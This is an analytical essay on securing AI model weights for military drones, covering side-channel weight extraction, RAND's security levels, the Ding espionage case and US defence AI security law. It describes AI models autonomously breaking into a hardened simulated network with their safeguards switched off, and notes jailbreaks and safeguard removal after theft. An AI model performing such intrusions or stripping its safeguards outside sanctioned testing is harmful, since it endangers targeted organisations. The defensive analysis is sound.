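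Horvath and colleagues wrote that they lacked the computing resources to extract a whole model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. They extracted each 16-bit weight in about six minutes. At that rate, extracting a drone model with 25 million weights would take one computer 285 years, or a thousand computers about three and a half months, if every layer were as easy as the first two. A state could afford that, but a developer that retrains every few weeks would have replaced the model by then.

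Deeper layers are much harder to extract when the weights have 8 bits, because the Orin Nano then combines four weights in each step. The attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values, unless they can arrange the inputs so that three of the four weights have no effect.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the attack, which predicts the combined signal of 32 parallel calculations on an Orin Nano instead of the signal of one. About 100,000 measurements were enough to recover an average weight, compared with millions in some of the earlier experiments. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network, again with inputs the researchers had chosen. The paper still describes extracting a full model as a challenging problem.

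They also pointed out that many developers adapt an open-source model by training only a small set of weights, and a thief who has the public model needs to extract only that set. If a drone developer had changed 1% of 25 million weights, the thousand computers would need about a day at BarraCUDA's speed, instead of three and a half months. A developer can avoid this weakness by retraining the whole model, but may have other reasons to prefer the cheaper method.

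Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. That is reasonable advice for factory cameras, but militaries can't follow it for attack drones, which the enemy may capture.

### TPUXtract

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) reported in *TPUXtract* that they recovered the architecture of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running AI on devices, with 99.91% accuracy. They did not try to recover the models' weights.

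They targeted a Coral Dev Board, a small computer with an Edge TPU. They removed its cooling fan and recorded the chip's emissions with a probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope and equipment that detected when the calculation began. They then ran their own trial layers on the same board and looked for the one whose signal matched best. Each layer had up to 5,530 possible settings, but working through one layer at a time kept the search manageable. The attacker needs physical access to the device, the ability to feed inputs to the model, and a way to run other models on the device, with or without permission.

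The researchers tested 18 ready-made vision models and got every setting right in 14 of them. The mistakes in the other four were small, such as counting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest one they tested, with 242 layers, about a month.

In many modern networks, a layer's output skips ahead and joins that of a later layer. The emissions show where these connections end but not always where they begin. The researchers assumed in their tests that the attacker would guess the starting points correctly, so the accuracy figure does not account for wrong guesses.

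The Russian drones in HUR's reports used Nvidia boards rather than Google's chip. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used timing and emissions to tell architectures apart on an Nvidia board, but Kurian and colleagues noted that the method works only for models the attacker already knows. The method may still be enough against a drone that uses a popular open-source detector.

### Protecting a model on a cheap drone

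No single measure stops all these attacks, and each costs the developer something.

| Measure | What it stops | What can still get past it | Cost on a cheap drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the files on a captured drive or memory chip | Theft of the key, or measurement of the running chip | Little money, but someone must manage the keys |
| Protected processor | Reading the key or starting altered software | Measurement of the running chip | Set-up work on every board, and harder repairs |
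| Disguised calculations | Most simple measurements of the weights | Imitation from the model's answers | Slower recognition |
| Erasure on loss | Later examination of the model | Any drone on which the erasure fails | Extra parts, and a risk of erasure by mistake |
| Limited onboard capability | Loss of whatever the drone doesn't carry | Loss of whatever it does carry | A less flexible weapon |

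Encryption is the obvious first step in protecting a captured drone's model. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the price of the V2U's Nvidia module at $249, and Nvidia's software for the Jetson Orin already supports encrypted storage, so adding encryption would mainly take engineers' time. Russia may have left the Molniya unencrypted because the system was experimental, but the reason is not public.

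The key is hard to protect because a drone that can start without outside help must contain it, and a finder who can read the key can decrypt the model. A protected processor keeps the key in a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read, and runs only software with a valid signature. That restriction would also make TPUXtract's trial layers harder to run. A protected processor would not stop BarraCUDA, because the chip has to use the real weights whenever the model runs.

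Developers can disguise a model's calculations by mixing the values with random numbers, which is called masking, or by changing the order of the multiplications each time. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding such protection to existing Edge TPUs. Horvath and colleagues warned that these measures slow the model down, which matters in a real-time system. Suppose masking halved the speed of a model that processes 24 pictures a second. A drone approaching a truck at 30 metres a second would then travel 2.5 metres between pictures instead of 1.25. Metal shielding doesn't slow the model, but someone who recovers the drone can remove the shielding.

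Erasure on loss can be quick, because the drone only has to destroy the key, which is tiny, and not the whole model. But it has to work nearly every time. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, 5% fail to explode, and erasure fails on 5% of those:

chance that at least one readable drone survives = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The developer's real odds may be worse, because a dead battery or a broken circuit could disable both the detonator and the erasure.

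One way to avoid this is for the launch crew to load the key just before take-off and keep it only in the computer's working memory. The key then disappears when the power fails, so a power failure that stops the warhead from detonating may also protect the model. A drone with a working battery would still need to erase the key actively. But a computer that restarts in flight can't recover its model, and an enemy could capture the keys from the launch crews.

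Developers can also store less data on the drone. It does not need training images or test records. A model for one mission needs to recognise only a few kinds of target, and the drone needs terrain pictures only for its own route. Even those pictures, on a captured Molniya, may show where it came from as well as where it was going.

If an operator chooses the target, the drone's model has less to do. But the drone then needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and it still carries the model that steers it over the last stretch. Drones that find targets without a link have to carry a capable model. An army could reserve its newest model for the attacks that most need it and put an older one on its other drones, which would probably miss more often.

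## 2023–2026: Security standards proposed for AI developers

An army can protect the model on its drones, but the developer keeps another copy on its own computers. Since 2023, most proposals for guarding such copies have come from people worried about large commercial models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would invest in protecting the weights of their unreleased models, but did not specify which attackers the protection should stop.

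### RAND's attack routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for leading AI companies. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it likely to appear soon.

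The methods fall into nine categories. Most of them have a counterpart among the known attacks on weapon makers.

| Category | One of RAND's examples | Comparable case in the defence industry |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks the latest fixes | Spyware at QinetiQ |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking staff or guessing passwords | The administrator's password at QinetiQ |
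| Undermining access control | A hidden flaw in the login system | None known publicly |
| Going around the main defences | Wrong settings, or a less secure second copy | Default passwords at an Australian aerospace subcontractor |
| AI-specific attacks | Training an imitation on the model's answers | None known publicly |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | Measuring a chip's emissions | Laboratory tests only |
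| Physical access | Breaking into protected hardware | Captured drones |
| Suppliers | Attacking software that the target uses | Possibly the drone makers in Taiwan |
| People | Bribery, extortion or placing a job candidate | North Korean IT workers at defence firms |

The experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. The scores helped determine which defences belonged at which security level. If the experts gave bribery a 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and a 3 for the next, measures against bribery would first appear at SL3, the lowest level meant to stop someone who could plausibly use it.

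These scores are informed opinion, not measurements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about state attackers. RAND (2024) warned that its assessments might be too low, because the public never hears of most advanced attacks. It also left out the poisoning of training data, because that is not a way to steal weights. A drone maker that followed the whole scheme could therefore still train its model on poisoned data, such as images of buses labelled as military vehicles.

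### Five attackers and five levels

RAND defined each class of attacker by the people, time and money available for one operation, and by what the attacker already has, such as hacking tools or a state's legal powers. Each security level should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Level | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
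| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | A second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Physical limits on how fast data can leave |
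| 5 | The same agencies on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 must also do everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND offered them as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a standard that an auditor could enforce.

The budgets were a simplification. RAND cautioned against judging an attack by its price, because a state can very cheaply reuse tools it has already built. An attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 may take an intelligence agency a few days of staff time.

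### A weapon developer at SL3

RAND designed its levels for models that fill terabytes and that customers use over the internet. The imagined drone company's model is so small that limiting outgoing data, one of the cheaper defences, would hardly protect it. To make stealing a copy take a year, the company would have to limit outgoing data to about 13 bits a second, which is less than two letters of text.

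Other parts of SL3 suit the company better. The company would keep the weights on a few dedicated machines and let engineers test the model through a program that returns results but not the weights. Two people would have to approve any sensitive operation. These rules help because the risk from insiders grows with the number of people who have access. If each of ten engineers had a 1% chance of selling the weights in a given year (a guess), the company would face an annual risk of almost 10%. With three such engineers the risk would be about 3%, and requiring a second approver would reduce it further.

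SL3 is expensive for a small firm, though. SL2 already requires qualified security staff available at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people on forty-hour weeks, an eighth of the company's workforce, unless it pays an outside firm. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and attack tests by an elite outside team. It also includes NIST SP 800-171 and, in future, the requirements of CMMC Level 3. By the Pentagon's estimate, those Level 3 requirements alone would cost a company with $7 million in annual revenue 7% of that revenue each year.

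RAND's list for SL3 includes, as a single item, the 110 requirements that the Pentagon sets for most contractors with sensitive files. Those requirements also overlap with many measures at the lower levels. All of SL3 together is meant to stop criminals and insiders, not the states behind most of the known thefts. RAND would place those states in class 4 or 5.

### SL5 and the drone that leaves the building

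SL5 would require training a drone's model on a network with no outside connection. New battlefield images could enter through a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. But the finished model has to be copied onto drones that the army flies towards the enemy. Spending heavily to secure the training site makes little sense if the enemy can read the model from a crashed drone.

Isolation is better suited to material that never needs to leave the company. Training images, test records and unused versions of the model could stay on the closed network, and the company could release only an encrypted, signed model file after two people had checked it. An enemy might still capture that model, but would not get the material needed to predict the next one. For a weapon maker, this seems a more sensible use of the upper security levels than applying them equally to every file. A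 firm whose large language model helps plan attacks from a data centre is closer to the case RAND had in mind, because the weights never have to go near the front.

### Cost, speed and the value of secrecy

RAND conceded the main practical objection to SL5, that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. It judged that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. Isolation also slows research, because engineers lose easy access to outside code, cloud services and each other's work. A company that adopts these measures before its rivals is therefore at a disadvantage.

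RAND replied in part that most of the work need not wait. It listed urgent steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, and thought companies could take most of them within about a year. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole weights file, so a restrictive interface may slow work less than engineers fear. RAND did not specify which models deserve such protection.

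Some critics questioned whether secrecy achieves much. A Stanford University policy brief quoted by VentureBeat found limited evidence that models with freely available weights add to the risks from existing technology. This is a good argument against guarding a vision model when anyone could download a similar one, but it is weaker when the model was trained on classified pictures from the front.

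### Later designs for SL5

Researchers have since tried to turn SL5 into a design a company could build. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility built to run a finished model and protect its weights from the most advanced states. Data diodes would separate the parts of the system, and engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behaved as designed. The operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. These limits might suit a model that changes twice a year, but not a drone model that its developer retrains every night.

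The techniques and know-how behind AI systems are also worth stealing, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to this material, listing 44 attack methods and proposing five levels of protection. Techniques and know-how are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. For a weapon maker, they would include knowledge of which training methods failed.

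Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what AI security needs most for *AI Security Priorities*. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and protected by the processor during use, ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. They also wanted public funding for measures that companies can't justify commercially, which would help with the first-mover problem.

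Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and would benefit from several of these recommendations. The paper discloses that its advice could enlarge Irregular's market, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking is based on a survey of people in the field and does not measure how much each step would improve security.

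### What AI companies promise

The leading companies have adopted parts of this approach, but none has publicly promised SL5 for its current models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its most capable model, with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and limits on outgoing data. It designed these controls to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

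Google DeepMind has tied its recommendations to RAND's levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework links security to how dangerous a model is. Its "Critical" threshold for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. When OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this threshold, it said it had scaled up its security controls to match, but did not state which of RAND's attackers those controls would stop.

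Governments have made some of this compulsory. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against non-state attackers and insiders. These rules apply to very large models, and the drone company's model is far below their thresholds. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

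### The record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of scientists wrote for governments, reported that no confirmed theft of a leading company's weights was known as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of the weights of one of the best models of its time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. In both cases the weights leaked after they had left the developer's own network.

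In early 2023 a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. RAND would count that as an attempt to imitate the weights, though the developers would have needed only ordinary access to the service.

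The lack of a confirmed theft is modestly encouraging for terabyte-sized models, because they are hard to remove unnoticed, but it is almost no evidence about whether small military models have been stolen.

### Linwei Ding

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files on the company's AI chips and on the software that makes thousands of them work together. This is the best-documented theft from a commercial AI developer. It involved no hacking, because Ding had legitimate access to the company's confidential files on its AI data centres, and he took no model weights.

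Ding got around Google's monitoring by pasting text from the files into the notes program on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Meanwhile Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office, which made it look as if Ding was at work there.

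Ding's defence argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this argument in January 2026 and convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Such wide access is still a security weakness. A company can put model weights behind an interface that prevents copying, but engineers need to read technical documents to do their jobs. A drone maker would have the same difficulty with its source code and drawings.

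The theft went on for about a year at a company with far more money for security than almost any weapon developer. It shows that limiting large transfers does little to protect valuable material when that material is text. It is unclear how useful the documents were, since Ding's start-up was not known to have built a competing system with them.

### Guidance for government systems

Governments have written most of their advice for organisations that run AI systems rather than for the companies that develop them. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run AI made by someone else. The agencies recommended isolating the model weights in protected storage and hardening every interface that could reach them, two measures that resemble RAND's.

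In May 2025, agencies from four of those countries added *AI Data Security*, which covers the data used to train and operate AI. They advised developers to record where data came from and to use digital signatures to detect later changes. Signatures would reveal whether someone had altered the drone's labels after the company signed them, but not whether a dishonest labeler had supplied false ones from the start, so the company would also need a second person to check a sample.

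In July 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide to the cybersecurity of its AI systems (DoD, 2025). The guide applies to systems run by the department or by contractors on its behalf. It covers the whole life of a system and calls for protecting the secrecy and integrity of the model and its data. The threats it considers come mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

The Pentagon's guide does not create new binding rules. Pentagon offices may choose which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and the guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in use. But the offices must still go through the department's normal security authorisation, record any departures from the standard controls and track the resulting risks. An official could therefore refuse to authorise the drone's software because its model was poorly protected. The guide applies less strongly to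 the computers where the company trains the model for its own product, because the company probably does not operate them on the Pentagon's behalf.

NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. It gives advice on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Adoption is voluntary, and organisations decide their own priorities.

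| Scheme | Assets covered | Attacker assumed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels, 2024 | Model weights | Five classes, from amateurs to top state operations | None |
| AI companies' policies | Mainly the weights of their most capable models | Mostly criminals and other non-state attackers, sometimes states | The companies' own promises, with some legal duties in California and the EU |
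| Allied deployment guidance, 2024 | Weights and the systems that run them | Not ranked | None |
| Allied data guidance, 2025 | Training and operating data | Anyone who can alter or supply the data | None |
| Pentagon guide, 2025 | The whole AI system and its data | Known attack methods, not ranked by attacker | Advice, but within a compulsory authorisation process |
| NIST's draft profile, 2025 | AI systems and an organisation's defences | Includes attackers who use AI, not ranked | None |

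RAND's scheme is the most useful for deciding how much security is enough, because it starts from a specified attacker, but nobody has to follow it. The Pentagon's guide is closer to an enforceable rule, but two offices could follow it and reach very different levels of protection. None of the six standards requires a weapon developer to protect model weights on its own network against a foreign state. Congress took up that gap in Section 1513 of the defence law for 2026.

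### A break-in for $168

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a result that puts RAND's budgets in doubt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The institute had built the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and had planted no weaknesses in it.

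The fictional company did sensitive commercial research, much like a weapon developer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate office, administration and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on each computer. The models began with a network connection but no password for the company's systems. They had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section, which would give them control of that section's Windows computers.

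GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A model that succeeds only about 78% of the time could still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs, but even that rate would be more than enough for a thief who can try again.

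Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, though it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The median costs of both Astra models were within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, and both models worked within its limit of several days. But the test conditions favoured the models, and some of those conditions matter less for a small weapon developer than for a large company.

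| Test condition | What it means for a forty-person developer |
|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' safeguards | An ordinary customer would face them, but someone who stole the weights could remove them |
| No people were watching the network | Probably true of a small company at night |
| One Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Depends on the company's settings |
| The computers lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards | Common at firms that are slow to update |
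| A router error let the models reach protected services early | A real attacker might have had to break into an outer computer first |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unlike most companies, but closer to an isolated defence network |
| The goal was a password, not stolen files | Copying a 50-megabyte model afterwards would be a small extra step |

The first condition is the most important. The $168 price covers only the use of the model, which OpenAI paid to develop and controls access to. An amateur would have to get past the safeguards or find an unguarded model of similar skill. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, a freely downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned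 that this finding did not predict whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps in ability.

Other evidence suggests that skilled human attackers still have an advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None used a new kind of weakness, and cheap open models had helped to lower the attackers' costs. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) cited AI's progress as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks.

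RAND's budgets therefore no longer seem a reliable guide to who can break into a network over the internet. They are more reliable for attacks that require people on site. A cheap AI model can write a convincing job offer, but it can't easily place a spy in the workshop, seize a building or attach a probe to a captured drone's chip. It would make more sense to rank attackers by what they can reach, such as an unguarded AI model, an employee or the hardware itself, than by how much they can spend. The five levels could remain, but measures that RAND reserved for SL3 or SL4 might be necessary against attackers with much smaller budgets.

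Defenders pay the same prices as attackers, so at $168 a run, the drone company could have a model attack its own network every month for about $2,000 a year. By comparison, the Pentagon expects a small firm to spend $35,000 a year on certification. The company would need the provider's permission to use a model without the usual safeguards, and someone with time to fix the weaknesses it found.

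## December 2025–December 2026: AI security rules for defence contracts and the suspension of outside audits

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. These rules could one day oblige a weapon developer to protect its model weights against a foreign state. Congress wanted them to build on CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' security, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside audits because it thought the programme was driving small companies out of defence work.

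### What Section 1513 covers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines covered AI as any AI or machine-learning system that the Pentagon acquires, together with all the components involved in developing and deploying it, several of which it names. If the Pentagon bought the imagined forty-person company's attack drone, the definition would cover the company's secrets roughly as follows.

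| What the company holds | Does Section 1513 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, by name |
| Source code | Yes, by name |
| Training images | Yes, as data used to develop the system |
| Training methods | Yes, as details of methods and algorithms |
| Test records | Probably; the text names only the software used for testing |
| Software-update keys | Probably, as a component of deployment |
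| Airframe drawings | Probably not, since they are not part of the AI system |

Section 1513 covers model weights more clearly than the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI), whose official examples do not include weights. It also covers know-how that a weights file does not contain, such as notes on which training methods failed.

The law applies to "covered entities", meaning anyone who has a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. That would include a cloud company that stores model weights for the Pentagon. "Other agreement" probably also covers the flexible deals the Pentagon uses for prototypes outside its ordinary purchasing rules.

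Subcontractors and privately funded developers could fall outside the rules. A subcontractor's agreement is with the prime contractor, not the Pentagon, so on a literal reading the drone company would not be a covered entity if it supplied its model to a larger firm. The Pentagon could close this gap by making prime contractors pass the duties down, as clause 7012 already does. Covering a company that is still developing its drone with investors' money would be harder, because the Pentagon has not acquired anything from it yet. The CUI rules don't cover such a company either.

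### What the rules must contain

Section 1513 calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

This is a better match for an AI weapon than NIST's 110 requirements, which do not deal with poisoned training data.

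The framework must make security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. It must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. These requirements may conflict for a small weapon. The drone's vision model is far less capable than a large language model, but an enemy whose trucks it targets might want it more. The Pentagon's interpretation of "highly capable" would determine whether the company falls into a strict tier or a light one.

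The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress therefore set the standard by comparison with the government's own computers, rather than by the attacker each level should stop, as RAND did. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the Army's NGC2 prototype was also a command system, and in September 2025 it kept no log of what its users did.

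Congress also worried that the rules could go too far, so it required the Pentagon to tailor them narrowly to each contractor's technology and tasks, and to weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development. Officials could cite the text to support either light or strict rules.

### Section 1512 and related provisions

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI and machine-learning systems used within the Pentagon. The policy must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Like the contractor framework, it must extend the department's existing security schemes. The Pentagon's 2025 guide on AI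 cybersecurity had mostly left offices to choose their own controls.

Other sections of the act bear on the same problem:

- Section 1507 stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams that attack its weapons in tests, unless it first gives Congress a certification.
- Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, with case-by-case waivers.
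- Section 1533 sets up a team to write a department-wide method for assessing AI models, including their security.
- Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states.

Section 6601 comes closest to addressing the kind of thief behind most known thefts from weapon makers, but it leads to guidance rather than contract terms. Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 each call for security requirements, so a contractor could face three overlapping sets unless the offices writing them coordinate.

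### From the statute to a contract

Section 1513 binds contractors only after the Secretary of Defense develops the framework and then amends DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action" to make contractors follow it. The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's standards and extend existing programmes such as CMMC.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the statute sets no deadline for either step. The framework must contain its own timetable, and the Pentagon had to send Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. Crowell & Moring also notes that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020. The first contracts with CMMC terms came almost six years after that act. At the same pace, AI security terms would reach contracts in late 2031. By then, a drone developer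 that retrains its model every few weeks would have replaced it dozens of times.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon had finished the framework by December 2026, or whether it delivered the progress report on time. The report was due to the congressional defence committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish it. The Pentagon's CMMC announcements in July 2026 did not mention the AI framework, although the two are supposed to fit together.

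### The suspension of July 2026

Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have made outside audits the norm, was due to begin on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended it and ordered a 60-day review of all of CMMC. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, issued a second memo the same day. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, Duffey told officials not to require outside audits in new solicitations and to remove the requirement from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

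The Department of War, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, gave its official reasons in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). It describes CMMC as a source of "prohibitive compliance costs" that forced innovative companies out of the defence industry and would delay new weapons. In the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Duffey added that the military could not expect companies to build quickly while they were "drowning in peacetime paperwork". Hegseth's 2025 memo on small drones had made much the same case for speed.

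Most of the underlying duties stayed in force.

| Requirement | After 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's 110 requirements, Revision 2 | Still in force |
| Reporting incidents within 72 hours | Still in force |
| Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | Still in force |
| Audit by an outside firm at Level 2 | Suspended |
| Audit by Pentagon assessors at Level 3 | Suspended |
| Other government assessments | Continue for selected contractors |
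| Penalties for false claims about security | Still in force |

Byte Back called the change a pause in verification, not a release from the duty to protect information. That is accurate for Level 2, because clause 7012 separately imposes its 110 requirements. It is less accurate for Level 3, which adds 24 requirements that clause 7012 does not include. A contractor whose contract loses its Level 3 terms probably no longer has to meet those 24. Few firms would have needed Level 3, but they were the ones the Pentagon thought foreign states most wanted to steal from.

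Contractors also face legal risk from careless self-assessment. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that the Justice Department is still pursuing false statements about cybersecurity, and that the risk may grow now that self-assessment is the main check. Byte Back warned that a firm's score could become "Exhibit A" in such a case. The risk may deter executives who know their score is false, but the MORSECORP case began with a complaint by the company's own head of security, and most small firms have no such position.

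On the day of the suspension, US agencies and 15 foreign partner agencies warned that Russian hackers were targeting badly configured routers at defence contractors and other organisations, a weakness that an outside auditor might have noticed. Three days later, Mayer Brown (2026) described proposed rules for protecting CUI in contracts across the US government. Other agencies were therefore preparing to add security duties while the Pentagon was reducing checks on its own contractors.

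### What the audits cost

The Pentagon relied heavily on figures from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the SBA estimated the cost at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside audit and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. The Pentagon's own estimates had been about $105,000 and $37,000, but the SBA presumably also counted the cost of meeting the 110 requirements.

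If so, the suspension removes the smaller part of the burden:

share of the cost that the suspension can save = (593,800 − 388,600) ÷ 593,800 ≈ 35%

The other 65% of the cost remains, because the firm must still meet the requirements and assess itself. For the drone company, with annual revenue of $7 million, the total would fall from 8.5% of a year's revenue to 5.6%. Despite this saving, a company that could not afford to comply before July probably still cannot, and it may be tempted to give itself a generous score.

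GovConWire quotes the SBA's head, Kelly Loeffler, as saying that CMMC affected over 100,000 small businesses and that costs approached $600,000. The two numbers describe different groups, so multiplying them would not give a total cost. The Pentagon expected only about 82,000 firms of any size to need Level 2 or 3, so many of Loeffler's 100,000 must be Level 1 firms, whose yearly check is far cheaper.

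Suppliers' accounts support the general complaint. In *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, Stone (2026) reported for Reuters that small and mid-sized aerospace firms put their costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that these costs and long waits for an audit were making them reconsider defence work. Lawyers also warned of trouble for international companies that have to satisfy conflicting privacy rules. However, neither Stone's article nor the Pentagon's announcement gives a count of firms that left because of CMMC. Counting them would be hard because small firms leave the defence market for many reasons.

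### Too few auditors

Davies's second, more practical reason was that there were too few assessors to do all the audits by November. Host (2026) had reported in May, in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that about 100 were available and that experts thought the programme needed thousands. In March, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had criticised the Pentagon for failing to plan for such a shortage.

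By the time of the review, about 2,000 contractors had used outside assessors, according to The Cyber AB, which accredits the audit firms. That was under 3% of the 76,598 the Pentagon expected to need a certificate. Keeping the November date would have shut many firms out of new contracts only because they were still waiting for an audit.

The shortage of assessors is a good argument for a slower timetable, but it does not show that outside audits are useless. The suspension may also make the shortage worse, because audit firms without customers have little reason to hire and train people. If the Pentagon brings the audits back, there could be fewer assessors than in July.

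### The argument over who should check

The Pentagon asked industry seven questions, which Holland & Knight (2026) lists. In several, it invited complaints, for example by asking which controls were most burdensome for little benefit and which reforms would lower barriers for small businesses. But it also asked which controls best protect CUI in practice and whether self-assessments improve security at all.

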